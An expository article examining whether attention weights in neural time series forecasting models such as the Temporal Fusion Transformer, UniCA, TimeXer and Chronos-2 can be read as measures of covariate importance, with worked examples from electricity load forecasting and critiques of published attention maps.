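# Attention weights as evidence of which covariates matter in forecasting models

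## Forecasting with covariates, and what it means for an input to matter

Time series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity, called the target, from its past values recorded at regular intervals, such as hours or days. Forecasters seldom use the target's past alone. A grid operator forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, also uses the weather and the calendar. These other inputs are called covariates, or exogenous variables. They are series or attributes that help forecast the target but are not targets themselves. Many neural forecasting models combine their covariates by attention, which averages several inputs using weights that the model computes anew for each forecast. The weights are easy to extract and plot, and researchers often interpret them as a ranking of the covariates by importance. Whether this interpretation is justified depends on how attention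 works and on what "importance" means.

### Kinds of covariate

Hourly electricity demand, or load, is a convenient example. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) forecasts it up to a year ahead for 24 European countries. Load is higher by day than by night and higher on weekdays than at weekends. A public holiday on a weekday often produces a load curve like a weekend's. The effect of temperature varies by country. French load rises steeply in cold weather because France relies on electric heating, while German load responds weakly.

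Suppose that at noon on Monday a forecaster wants to predict the load for the next 24 hours from the temperature, the hour of the day, and a holiday flag that equals 1 on public holidays and 0 otherwise. She already knows the hours and holiday status for that period, so both are known-future covariates. Her temperature record stops at noon, so temperature is a past-only covariate. If she buys a weather forecast, the predicted temperatures, with their errors, become a known-future covariate. Zimmermann and Ziel, working a year ahead, had to forecast temperature themselves and got little more than the usual seasonal pattern. An attribute that stays the same throughout a series, such as the country, is a static covariate. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) sorts inputs in the same way. *Unified Zero-Shot Time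 Series Forecasting* (2026), on the forecasting library Darts, separates past and future covariates by date, with past covariates running up to the start of the forecast and future covariates up to its end.

In practice, it matters whether a covariate's future values are known. *$t_0$* (2026) introduces a time series foundation model, which is pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones with little or no further training. On a public benchmark, giving the model covariates raised its skill (accuracy relative to a simple baseline) by 6.3 points on tasks with known-future covariates and by 2.7 points on tasks with only past covariates.

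The models may account for part of that gap. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) describes a test in which another foundation model, Chronos-2, forecast random walks when given a covariate that copied the target. When the covariate's future values were available, the forecast was nearly perfect. In other tests, only the covariate's past values were available, but the covariate ran ahead of the target, so those values already contained the target's upcoming values. The model failed to use them. A model therefore doesn't necessarily use a covariate it is given.

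### How attention combines inputs

Suppose a model must merge the three load covariates at one hour into a single signal. For each covariate, it computes a score, a number that sets how heavily the covariate will count, and a value vector, a list of numbers that encodes the covariate's content. In the most common design, the model computes the score by comparing a query vector for the position it is working on with a key vector for the input. Other designs use a small neural network to compute the score.

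A function called softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into attention weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The model multiplies each input's value vector by its weight to get that input's contribution, then adds up the contributions. A small table can show the whole calculation, using invented scores and value vectors of two numbers each.

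| Covariate | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of day | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (2, 1) | (1.330, 0.665) |
| Temperature | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, −1) | (0.245, −0.245) |
| Holiday flag | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (−1, 2) | (−0.090, 0.180) |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (1.485, 0.600) |

The weights sum to one, so each covariate's weight also depends on the scores of the others. If the holiday flag's score rises from 0 to 3 on a holiday, its weight rises to 0.665 and the weight on hour of day drops from 0.665 to 0.245, although the score and value vector for hour of day have not changed. Softmax also distributes the full weight even when no covariate is useful, so three useless covariates with equal scores would receive a third each.

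The attention step usually comes with a residual connection, which adds a signal unchanged to the layer's output. If $z$ is the signal from the load history and $c$ is the weighted average of the covariates, the layer passes on $z + c$. The load history can then reach the forecast by a path that has no attention weights.

A gate is a learned multiplier, usually between 0 and 1, that scales a signal before the model adds it, as in $z + g \times c$. Lim and colleagues use gates so that their model can skip components that are unnecessary for a given dataset. With $g = 0.05$, the average in the table shrinks from (1.485, 0.600) to about (0.074, 0.030), but the three weights do not change.

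### Four meanings of "matter"

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define what would make an input irrelevant, and they find several definitions that can disagree about the same input. For a load forecast, "does temperature matter?" can mean at least four different questions.

An input can matter in the sense that it changed one particular forecast, such as the predicted load for six o'clock this evening. To test this for temperature, we can change its value, hold the other inputs fixed and run the model again. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity, how much the output moves when the input changes, from saliency, the effect of the value that the input actually has. A model of French load may be very sensitive to temperature, yet temperature may contribute almost nothing to its forecast for an evening of average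 warmth. Similarly, Labour Day fell on a Sunday in 2016 and German load barely dropped, so the holiday flag should have hardly changed a good model's forecast for that day.

*Does the model's accuracy depend on the covariate?* This question is about one fitted model over many forecasts. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, scramble a covariate by replacing its values with those from unrelated observations, then divide the model's error after scrambling by its normal error. They call this ratio model reliance. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the covariate. The term can easily be extended to the change in the forecast itself. Model reliance is a property of the fitted model, and Fisher and colleagues stress that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while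 relying on quite different covariates.

*Does it have added predictive value?* Now the subject is the data: how far does the covariate lower the best achievable error for a forecaster who already has the target's history and the other inputs? Nobody can observe the best achievable error, but comparing a good model with and without the covariate gives an approximation. Zimmermann and Ziel did so for a year-ahead horizon. Their average absolute errors, in gigawatts, were:

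| | Full model | Without holidays | Without temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.324 | 2.693 | 2.439 |
| France | 3.761 | 3.804 | 4.438 |

Leaving out holidays raised the German error by 16 per cent and the French error by 1 per cent. Leaving out temperature raised the German error by 5 per cent and the French error by 18 per cent. The two inputs rank in opposite order in the two countries, which is a reason to be wary of any general ranking of covariates for load forecasting.

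These figures still depend on the family of models used. The study's temperature forecasts contained mostly seasonal patterns, which the model already represented with separate calendar terms, so some of the gain may come from an easier fit rather than new information about the coming year. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, the target is the square of one input. A second input containing that square adds no information, yet a linear model does worse without it. Holidays are a related complication. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) reports that handling them properly may improve forecasts substantially even for ordinary days. Presumably a model without a holiday flag mixes holidays into its estimate of a normal weekday.

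An input can matter in the sense that it causes the target, as temperature does if load would change when somebody set the temperature and left everything else alone. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *WhatIf-Bench* that historical records seldom settle whether this is so. They used simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, imposed known effects of covariates on the targets, and tested how well forecasting models predicted the effect of a further change. The models improved on a naive baseline by 48 to 85 per cent when the change repeated covariate values from the history, and by −7 to 50 per cent when it went beyond those values. Accuracy under familiar conditions is thus weak evidence that a model has captured how a covariate affects the target.

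The four answers can differ for a single covariate. When forecasting French load one hour ahead in January, cold weather causes load through heating, but the load of the past few hours already reflects the cold, so the latest temperature reading may add almost nothing to the best forecast. One model might ignore temperature and use recent load, with a model reliance of 1. Another, equally accurate, might draw half its signal from temperature and half from recent load, and scrambling the temperature would make it much less accurate. On an evening when the temperature is at its average, replacing the reading with that average would not change even the second model's forecast. In this example, temperature causes the target but has almost no added predictive value, while its effect on accuracy varies with the model and its effect on the forecast varies with the evening. Raskutti and colleagues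 prove simple versions of the two main points: a cause becomes uninformative once the forecaster has the intermediate variable through which it acts, and a model can depend on each of two identical inputs although either could be dropped without losing accuracy.

An attention weight is a share in an average taken at one point inside the model. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues on the electricity use of 370 customers, the past hour of day received a median weight of 0.462 and past consumption 0.359. By construction, these weights do not measure changes in the forecast, accuracy, information in the data or causes, so connecting them with any of these takes further evidence.

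### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models, and two terms from it are useful here. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

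In the load example, a chart that puts most of the attention weight on temperature during a cold snap would look right to any engineer, even if the gate had closed and the forecast had come from the load history alone. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also make no exemption for models with built-in explanations, including attention, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified like any other.

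They do not expect an explanation to match the model on every input, though, because explanations simplify. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about verbal descriptions of a language model's internal states, adopts this graded view and adds that a check is useful only if the explanation can fail it.

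An explanation that is faithful to a model may still be a poor guide to the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the difference with Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without giving it body mass index. One way of computing the values gave body mass index no credit, since the model never used it. Another gave it some credit because it correlates with inputs that the model did use. Chen and colleagues defend both. The first suits a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model responded to. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about the particular model, and in their simulation the second method found more of the true genes.

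### The claims at issue

Forecasting papers often draw conclusions about covariates from a chart of attention weights without saying in what sense the covariates matter. *UniCA* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example, and it draws two conclusions from the same chart. UniCA is an adapter, a small trained module that feeds covariates into a frozen foundation model. Han and colleagues plotted the attention weights over time for one sample from a solar power dataset whose inputs include satellite images. An input labelled Covariate 13 had the highest weights throughout. They linked this to its rich temporal patterns and strong correlation with the target, and took it as a sign that the module can identify informative covariates. Because the target itself did not receive especially large weights, they also inferred that the module learns to "complement, rather than duplicate" the target's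 signals.

The inference about Covariate 13 treats a weight as a measure of importance without defining importance. The inference about complementing also requires that the covariate add predictive value rather than duplicate information already in the target's history. Whether it does is a fact about the data, which a model's internal weights may or may not reflect. The question is how far attention weights can support either conclusion, and what other evidence could.

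## How forecasting models fuse covariates by attention

"Attention weight" refers to different quantities in different forecasting models. In UniCA, a small network scores the covariates against one another without using the target. TimeXer, a 2024 model, scores each covariate by comparing it with the target. Some models merge all their covariates first and then weight stretches of time, so no covariate has its own weight. A chart of weights can look much the same in all these cases. To interpret one, a reader needs to know what the model computes the weights from, what the weights multiply, and which signals reach the forecast without passing through them.

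All these models first turn their inputs into vectors called tokens. Each token represents one piece of the input, such as Monday's load or the whole temperature record. Many models make tokens from patches, which are runs of consecutive time steps.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

UniCA's fusion step is a simplified version of one part of the Temporal Fusion Transformer, the model that Lim and colleagues introduced in 2019. The older model turns variable $j$ at time $t$ into a vector $\xi_t^{(j)}$, strings the vectors of all $m$ variables together into one long vector $\Xi_t$, and then carries out three steps:

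$$w_t = \text{softmax}\big(\text{GRN}(\Xi_t, c_s)\big)$$

$$\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)} = \text{GRN}_j\big(\xi_t^{(j)}\big)$$

$$\tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_t^{(j)}\, \tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

The numbers $w_t^{(j)}$ are the variable selection weights, and the processed vectors $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$ are the value vectors that they multiply. The vector $c_s$ summarises the static covariates. GRN stands for gated residual network, a small neural network that takes a vector $a$ and, optionally, a context vector $c$:

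$$\text{GRN}(a, c) = \text{LayerNorm}\big(a + \text{GLU}(\eta_1)\big), \quad \eta_1 = W_1\eta_2 + b_1, \quad \eta_2 = \text{ELU}(W_2 a + W_3 c + b_2)$$

$$\text{GLU}(\gamma) = \sigma(W_4\gamma + b_4) \odot (W_5\gamma + b_5)$$

ELU is a simple non-linear function, LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and the model learns the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$. The gated linear unit (GLU) is the gate. Its first factor holds a multiplier for each entry of the second factor, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. When all the multipliers are close to 0, the network outputs little more than a rescaled $a$.

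The scores come from $\Xi_t$, which contains every variable, so a variable can affect the forecast even when its own weight is close to zero. For example, if the network moves weight from the hour of day to the temperature on public holidays, the holiday flag changes the forecast by changing the other weights, but a chart of weights might still show it near the bottom.

The model repeats this procedure for static, past and future inputs, with a separate softmax for each. In the load example, the past set might contain load, temperature, hour of day and the holiday flag, and the future set only hour of day and the holiday flag. An equal share would be 0.25 in the past set and 0.5 in the future set. A weight of 0.4 on hour of day is well above an equal share in the past set but below it in the future set, so weights from different sets can't be compared directly.

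The past inputs that compete for selection weight include the target's own history. In Lim and colleagues' electricity experiment, past hour of day received more weight than past consumption, the series being forecast. Apart from its effect on the scores, past consumption can influence the forecast only through its selection weight, because every later layer works on the combined vector $\tilde{\xi}_t$.

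Those later layers include a recurrent network, which reads the time steps in order and carries a memory forward, followed by attention across time steps. In the electricity experiment, the model used the past 168 hours to forecast the next 24. For each forecast hour, the attention layer spreads its weight over the past week and the forecast hours leading up to that hour. These weights might show that the same hour yesterday counted heavily, but they cannot separate yesterday's temperature from yesterday's load, because each hour's vector already blends all the variables.

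Lim and colleagues changed the standard form of attention here, for a reason that bears on most of the models below. Ordinary attention runs several heads in parallel, each with its own scores and its own value vectors, and then combines the results. Because the heads multiply different values, Lim and colleagues argue, the weights alone would not indicate a feature's importance. Their layer makes all $H$ heads share one set of values, $VW_V$, and averages the heads' weight matrices $A_h$:

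$$\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h\Big) V W_V$$

Even so, information can bypass this layer. Gated residual connections of the form $\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{GLU}(y))$ run around the recurrent network, the attention layer, and the whole block that contains the attention. Through them, tomorrow evening's holiday flag, once scaled by its selection weight, can reach tomorrow evening's forecast without any weighting over time. Static covariates have further routes, because the model condenses them into four context vectors. One feeds the selection scores, two set the starting state of the recurrent network, and the fourth enters a GRN just before the attention layer. The past and future selection weights do not directly reflect any of these routes.

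### UniCA

UniCA attaches a similar selection step to its frozen foundation model. Han and colleagues divide this model into a tokenizer $\mathcal{T}$ that turns a series into tokens, an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ that extracts patterns over time, and a predictor $\mathcal{P}$ that produces the forecast. The tokenizer turns the target's history $Y_{1:T}$ into the tokens $Z = \mathcal{T}(Y_{1:T})$.

UniCA first converts covariates such as images, text and categories into numerical series. An encoder suited to the type of input extracts features, and a learned linear layer turns these into a few series, four by default. Each series gets its own weight in the softmax. An entry in a UniCA weight map may therefore represent a learned series rather than a measured variable, and the weight of one image source is spread over several entries.

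The past covariates $C_{1:T}$ and static covariates $S$ then pass through these steps:

$$E_C = \mathcal{T}(C_{1:T}), \qquad E_S = \rho(S)$$

$$Z_C = \text{softmax}(A)\,V, \qquad A = \text{GRN}\big(\text{flat}(E_C), E_S\big), \qquad V = \text{GRN}(E_C)$$

$$\tilde{Z} = Z + \text{GLU}(Z_C)$$

$$\tilde{H} = \mathcal{E}(\tilde{Z})$$

Here $\rho$ is a new layer that turns static covariates into vectors, and $\text{flat}$ concatenates the covariates' tokens, as in $\Xi_t$ above. For each token position in time, the softmax gives one weight to each covariate series. The model takes the weighted sum of the value vectors $V$, passes it through a gate, and adds the result to the target's tokens, which the frozen encoder then processes.

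The formula for $A$ does not include the target, so two days with identical covariates but very different load histories would get identical weights. Training adjusts the scoring network to reduce forecast error, so the weights may reflect which covariates usually help, but they can't depend on the target's values in a particular sample. The target also has no entry in this softmax, because it passes through $Z$, an unweighted residual connection. As the equations stand, Han and colleagues' remark that their map does not overly emphasise the target cannot refer to these weights.

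Static covariates enter only the attention scores. They have no value vector and no attention weight to plot. In retail data, for example, a shop's identity can affect the forecast only by shifting weight among covariates such as price and promotion.

Interpreting an attention weight also requires knowing which inputs share the softmax. Han and colleagues list a temperature series as the only covariate for seven of the twelve datasets without images or text, all seven of which record electricity load. If temperature were the only input, the softmax would always give it a weight of 1. But their preprocessing adds calendar features such as hour, weekday and month, so temperature's weight depends on its score relative to those features, which the dataset descriptions do not mention.

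Known-future covariates also join the model after the frozen encoder:

$$E_F = \mathcal{T}(C_{T+1:T+H})$$

$$Z_F = \text{softmax}(A_F)\,V_F$$

$$[\hat{H}, \hat{Z}_F] = \text{SelfAttn}\big([\tilde{H}, Z_F]\big)$$

$$\hat{Y}_{T+1:T+H} = \mathcal{P}(\hat{H})$$

The model computes $A_F$ and $V_F$ from the future covariates in the same way as $A$ and $V$, with the static covariates as context. It then applies self-attention to the pooled result and the encoded history together, scoring each token against every token in the sequence. The predictor uses only $\hat{H}$, the part of the output at the past positions. Tomorrow's holiday flag therefore reaches the forecast through two weights. The pooling step weights it against the other future covariates, and the self-attention step weights the pooled token against the history tokens. Han and colleagues put a gate on the past covariates but show none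 on this path.

### TimeXer and iTransformer

In cross-attention, the target supplies the query and the covariates supply the keys and values. The weights therefore depend on the target's state, which they cannot do in UniCA's pooling. TimeXer, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, uses cross-attention. *Expert System for Bitcoin Forecasting* (2025) applies TimeXer to the Bitcoin price and describes the model's three kinds of token. The target has a token for each patch and one global token that gathers information from the whole series. Each covariate has a single token for its entire record.

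The model alternates between two operations, as *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) explains. Self-attention mixes the target's own patches, and cross-attention then brings in the covariates. With $q$ as the query from the global token, $k_j$ as the key of covariate $j$ and $d$ as the length of these vectors, the weights are

$$w_j = \text{softmax}_j\big(q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d}\big)$$

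The attention weights multiply the covariates' value vectors, and the sum of the weighted vectors updates the global token. The patch tokens receive covariate information indirectly, when the next round of self-attention mixes the global token with them.

Each covariate has one token for its whole record, so a reader cannot tell from a weight of 0.6 on temperature whether last night's cold or last week's mattered. The softmax also has no entry for using no covariate. If the Bitcoin model's only covariate is its measure of global liquidity, it gets a weight of 1 in every head on every day. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that TimeXer's users must choose suitable covariates themselves and that unsuitable ones can reduce its accuracy, so users cannot rely on the weights to filter out a bad choice.

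The target's patches meanwhile have a residual connection around each attention layer, so they can reach the forecast without competing with any covariate.

iTransformer, published by Liu and colleagues in 2024, removes the distinction between target and covariate. According to *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), it makes one token from the entire history of each series, applies attention across the series, and projects each series' final token to that series' forecast. A load model with temperature as an input would therefore forecast the temperature as well. For the token $h_i$ of series $i$, one attention layer computes

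$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{j} w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)$$

The row of weights for load, the target, includes an entry for load itself, so load shares the attention weight with its covariates, as in the Temporal Fusion Transformer. Here, though, the residual term $h_i$ also carries load's token forward without attention weighting. The forecast can therefore depend almost entirely on load even when load has a small weight in its own row.

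*Quantum Neural Network Architectures for Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) describes iTransformer as capturing correlations between variables in an interpretable way. Its attention weights are easiest to interpret in the first layer, where the temperature token contains only temperature. After one layer, that token also contains information from load and every other series, so a later weight on "temperature" is a weight on the mixture.

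Another limit is that the model normalises each series by its own mean and variance, so the token lacks both, as *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) points out. A week at around −5 degrees and a week at around 15 degrees produce the same temperature token if their ups and downs match. In such a model, attention to temperature is attention to the shape of the recent record, without the level, which matters for French heating. The paper also notes that attention is the only part of iTransformer that reads other series or the calendar tokens added to them.

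### Chronos-2 and CITRAS-FM

Recent foundation models apply attention across variables patch by patch, so a covariate can have a different weight on different days. One of them is Chronos-2, the Amazon model that failed to exploit leading covariates in the random-walk tests described earlier. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of layer that alternate. Time attention mixes patches within one series. Group attention mixes tokens at the same patch position across all the series in a group, such as a target and its covariates. A list of group labels determines which series may exchange information.

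Each token combines the values in its patch with their position in time and a mask that marks which values are available. Known-future covariates have real values in the patches of the forecast period. The target and the past-only covariates have zeros there, and the mask marks those values as missing. The forecast comes from the target's tokens in those future patches.

This arrangement changes what a weight on a past-only covariate means. Suppose the forecaster has temperature readings up to noon on Monday and no weather forecast. The temperature token for Tuesday starts without a reading and gets its content only from earlier readings, through time attention. A large weight on this token from Tuesday's load token is therefore a weight on the model's own extension of the temperature history. With a weather forecast, the same weight would apply to a token that contains predicted temperatures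 for Tuesday, but a chart of group attention would look the same in both cases.

When there is a single target, Chronos-2 replaces each category in a categorical covariate with a number based on that category's relationship to the target. The covariate therefore contains information from the target's history before any attention takes place. For example, a label such as "Sunday" or "public holiday" might become a number that reflects the load on such days.

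The model also places a special token, which Ansari and colleagues call an attention sink, between the history and the forecast period. A layer can assign it any weight not needed elsewhere, so a high weight on it is not a sign of useful content.

Putting each series in its own group stops information from passing between series and leaves an ordinary single-series model. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report in *Chronos-2* that group attention raised the average skill score by 4.1 points over this mode on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The average includes tasks with several targets and tasks with no covariates, so the gain reflects group attention as a whole, not covariates alone.

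CITRAS-FM, a much smaller model from Hitachi with about 7 million parameters, has a more transparent layout. Yamaguchi, Suemitsu and colleagues (2026), in *CITRAS-FM*, first apply attention over time within each series, and each patch can draw only on earlier patches. A cross-variate layer then updates the target's token at patch $i$, with queries from the target and keys and values from this set:

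$$\big[H_i^{\text{target}},\; H_i^{\text{past-only}},\; H_{i+1}^{\text{known-future}}\big]$$

Yamaguchi and colleagues use Shifted Attention, which combines the current patch's tokens for the target and past-only covariates with the next patch's tokens for the known-future covariates. Removing it lowered the skill score from 39.0 to 36.4 on the 42 benchmark tasks with covariates.

One of their examples forecasts hourly electricity prices a day ahead, with public forecasts of grid load and wind power as covariates. Each patch is 24 steps long, so it covers a day. To forecast tomorrow's prices, the token for today's prices distributes its attention weight over three tokens: today's prices, tomorrow's load and tomorrow's wind. The model has eight heads and two cross-variate layers, so one forecast produces sixteen sets of three weights. Anyone who wants a single ranking of load and wind has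 to choose how to combine these sets. Lim and colleagues' objection to reading the weights alone also applies, because each head has its own value vectors.

According to the equations, the cross-variate layer changes only the target's tokens, so a load or wind token never takes in information from other variables, unlike in iTransformer. Each load or wind token still summarises its own past because attention over time has already run, so a weight on tomorrow's wind also covers the wind of previous days. The target's token takes in covariate information at the first cross-variate layer, and by the second layer a weight on "price" is partly a weight on load and wind.

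An attention weight can be computed from different data than the value it multiplies. For example, an earlier version of the model paired the key of a known-future covariate at one patch with the value from the next patch, so today's wind determined the weight on tomorrow's wind.

### Covariates without weights, and forecasts without attention

Attention can also combine covariates without giving any of them its own weight. *MoHETS* (Ortigossa, Lutsker and Segal, 2026) joins the target and the covariates at each time step and passes them through a linear layer before cutting the result into patches, which supply the keys and values for cross-attention. Each weight therefore applies to a stretch of time that contains the target, the weather and the calendar together. The weights can suggest which days mattered, but they cannot rank the covariates or separate their combined influence from the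 target's.

At the other end of the model, a residual connection can carry a complete forecast past the attention layers. Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues (2026), in *TAFSUT*, train an adapter that starts from the forecast of a frozen single-series model. The adapter attends over time and across variables, and its output is a correction, $\delta$, that the system adds to the original forecast:

$$\tilde{Q} = \tilde{Q}^0 + \delta$$

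$\tilde{Q}^0$ contains the frozen model's predicted quantiles, the levels below which the target should fall with a given probability, on a normalised scale. It depends only on the target's history and is part of the final forecast whatever the adapter's weights are. A gate in the adapter scales the output of each attention head, and from the second block onwards the attention weights multiply a learned mixture of the current values and the first block's values. With eight blocks and ten heads, the adapter has eighty sets of attention weights across variables at each patch position, all used only to compute its correction to the frozen model's forecast.

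The table sets out how to interpret a weight in each design.

| Design | What one weight is | What a map of the weights leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, variable selection | One variable's share of the combined input at one time step, within the static, past or future set | Any common scale across the three sets; a variable's effect on the other weights; the separate routes for static covariates |
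| Temporal Fusion Transformer, attention over time | One time step's share, averaged over heads | Which variable mattered at that step; the gated connections around the layer |
| UniCA, pooling | One covariate series' share of the pooled covariate signal at one token position | The target's own tokens; the gate on past covariates; the effect of static covariates |
| UniCA, self-attention after the encoder | The share of one token from the history or from the pooled future covariates | Which covariate mattered within a pooled token |
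| TimeXer | One covariate's share in an update of the target's global token, for one layer and head | Timing within the covariate's record; the target's patches, which have no entry |
| iTransformer | One series' share in an update of another series' token, or of its own | The level of each series; the mixing of series in earlier layers; the residual connection |
| Chronos-2, group attention | One series' share in an update at one patch position, for one layer and head | Whether the token holds real future values; the work of time attention; the residual connection |
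| CITRAS-FM | The share of the target's current patch, a past-only covariate's current patch or a known-future covariate's next patch | The history inside each token; covariate information already in the target's token; the residual connection |
| MoHETS | One time patch's share, with target and covariates merged | Every individual covariate |
| TAFSUT adapter | One series' share in an update inside the correction network | The frozen forecast; the size of the correction |

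## What published attention maps show

Many papers that use the models described above include a chart of their weights and call it a chart of variable importance. *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution* (2026), which uses a Temporal Fusion Transformer as a fast substitute for a simulation, presents the variable selection weights as insight into which variables are important. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) proposes a different way to explain forecasts but also treats the Temporal Fusion Transformer's past and future weights as feature importance. *Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) interprets the weights as the influence of each input on the final prediction. In one example, the system's observed outputs were the only input in their set, so softmax always gave them an importance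 weight of 1.0.

Some researchers reject using attention weights to rank inputs. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (2026) compares a transformer with a method built on decision trees. It shuffles groups of inputs in both models and measures the loss of accuracy. It does not rank the transformer's inputs by attention because the weights are "not a direct measure of predictive contribution".

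### Importance charts in software

Some forecasting libraries include the chart as a standard feature. In Darts, one function draws bar charts titled "Encoder variable importance" for past inputs, "Decoder variable importance" for future inputs and "Static variable importance" for static covariates. The axis label is "Variable importance in %". To get each bar, the code averages a variable's selection weight over the time steps in the window and multiplies the average by 100. A bar of 40 per cent therefore means that the variable's average share of the combined input was 0.4, not that the variable accounts for 40 per cent of the forecast or of its accuracy.

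For each series, the chart shows the weights from only one forecast, made from the end of the series. If the series ends just before a public holiday, the bars may look different from those for an ordinary week. Darts can also add its own input, which marks each time step's position relative to the start of the forecast. This input receives a share of the weight and appears among the covariates.

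### UniCA's samples

Han and colleagues present attention maps for one sample in their main text and eight in an appendix. The appendix samples include two from each of four datasets: solar power, electricity load, electricity prices and the electricity use of buildings. Han and colleagues give no rule for choosing any of the samples.

In the main text, Han and colleagues give no weights for Covariate 13, the input that came first in the solar sample, and do not say what it measures. The solar dataset combines satellite images with weather predictions, and UniCA adds calendar features, so the label could refer to any of these. A meteorologist therefore couldn't judge whether the choice makes sense. Han and colleagues cite a strong correlation with the target but report no coefficient for this covariate. Elsewhere they report correlations of −0.149, 0.415, 0.310 and 0.222 between solar output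 and the first four series that UniCA learned from its non-numerical inputs, but they do not say whether Covariate 13 is one of these. Many series with a daily cycle will correlate with solar output anyway, because it follows the sun.

The appendix contains two more solar samples, for which Han and colleagues report some weights:

| Solar sample | High weight | Low weight |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Covariate 13 (no figure given) | Not given |
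| Appendix, first sample | Covariate 18: 0.8323 | Covariate 7: 0.0125 |
| Appendix, second sample | Covariate 18: 0.8586 | Covariate 24: 0.0077 |

The covariates are numbered up to at least 24, so an equal share of attention would be about 0.04. Covariate 18 has roughly twenty times that, and Han and colleagues conclude that the adapter focuses on the most relevant covariates and filters out noise from the rest. But in the main text, a different covariate came first on the same dataset. The numbering may differ between the figures, since Han and colleagues tried between 1 and 16 learned series for each image or text source, and changing that number could shift the labels. The maps may also come from separately trained adapters, or the ranking may vary between solar plants or days. The paper does not discuss the difference, and each explanation would change what a reader could conclude about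 Covariate 13.

Han and colleagues also plot the forecast for each appendix sample with and without the adapter. The adapted forecasts follow the actual values more closely, which the researchers attribute to UniCA's ability to identify important covariates. But each comparison tests the whole adapter on one sample, so it cannot separate the effect of Covariate 18 from that of the other inputs.

The displayed samples may not be typical either. Over the whole solar test set, the adapter's benefit depended on the foundation model. With Google's TimesFM, UniCA reduced the mean absolute error, measured relative to a naive forecast, by 6.5 per cent, from 0.245 to 0.229. With Amazon's Chronos-Bolt, the full results give 0.193 both with and without the adapter, although the main text reports a 5.9 per cent reduction. The appendix text does not identify the foundation model that produced the displayed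 forecasts. If it was Chronos-Bolt, weights above 0.8 appeared in a model whose average error was not reduced by its covariates.

A few samples also give little evidence of how often a pattern occurs. The load dataset in the appendix has 60,600 hourly values. Han and colleagues reserve a tenth of them for testing and forecast 48 hours ahead from every possible starting hour, which produces about 6,000 overlapping forecasts, of which the appendix shows two. Even if a covariate came first in only 22 per cent of all forecasts, it would come first in both of two randomly drawn forecasts about 5 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Two random samples that agree therefore give only a weak lower limit on how often the covariate comes first, and that limit does not hold when researchers choose which samples to display.

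### Weights summarised over many forecasts

*Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Arik and Pfister, 2021), Google's announcement of the Temporal Fusion Transformer, summarizes the model's variable selection weights over many forecasts of grocery sales. It lists the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each variable's weight. The weight is about the same in most forecasts if the 10th and 90th percentiles are close together, and depends on the circumstances if they are far apart. The largest weights went to the specific store and item among static variables, and to the promotion period and national holiday among future variables.

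For every set, the table prints weights above 0.1 in bold. In a set of eight variables, the average weight is 0.125, so a variable with a below-average weight could still appear in bold.

The weights describe a step inside a model, but Arik and Pfister write that they let a reader observe "how different variables impact retail sales", which is a claim about shops and customers. The static variables illustrate the difference. Han and colleagues, who use the same sales data, list its static covariates as city, state, store type, store cluster, product family, product class and whether the product is perishable. Each store has one city and one type, and each item has one family and one class, so someone who knows the store number and item number could look up all the rest. The other static variables therefore add no predictive value in the strict sense, though they may make the patterns easier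 to learn. Their weights cannot be a ranking of how much information each one adds.

The holiday flag equals 0 on most days, so a large typical weight on it is mostly a weight on the information that there is no holiday. That information is useful to a forecaster, but a reader might easily take the table to mean that holidays drive a large part of sales. Checking whether they do would require comparing the weights and forecasts on holidays with those on ordinary days.

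### Three sources for the same rain

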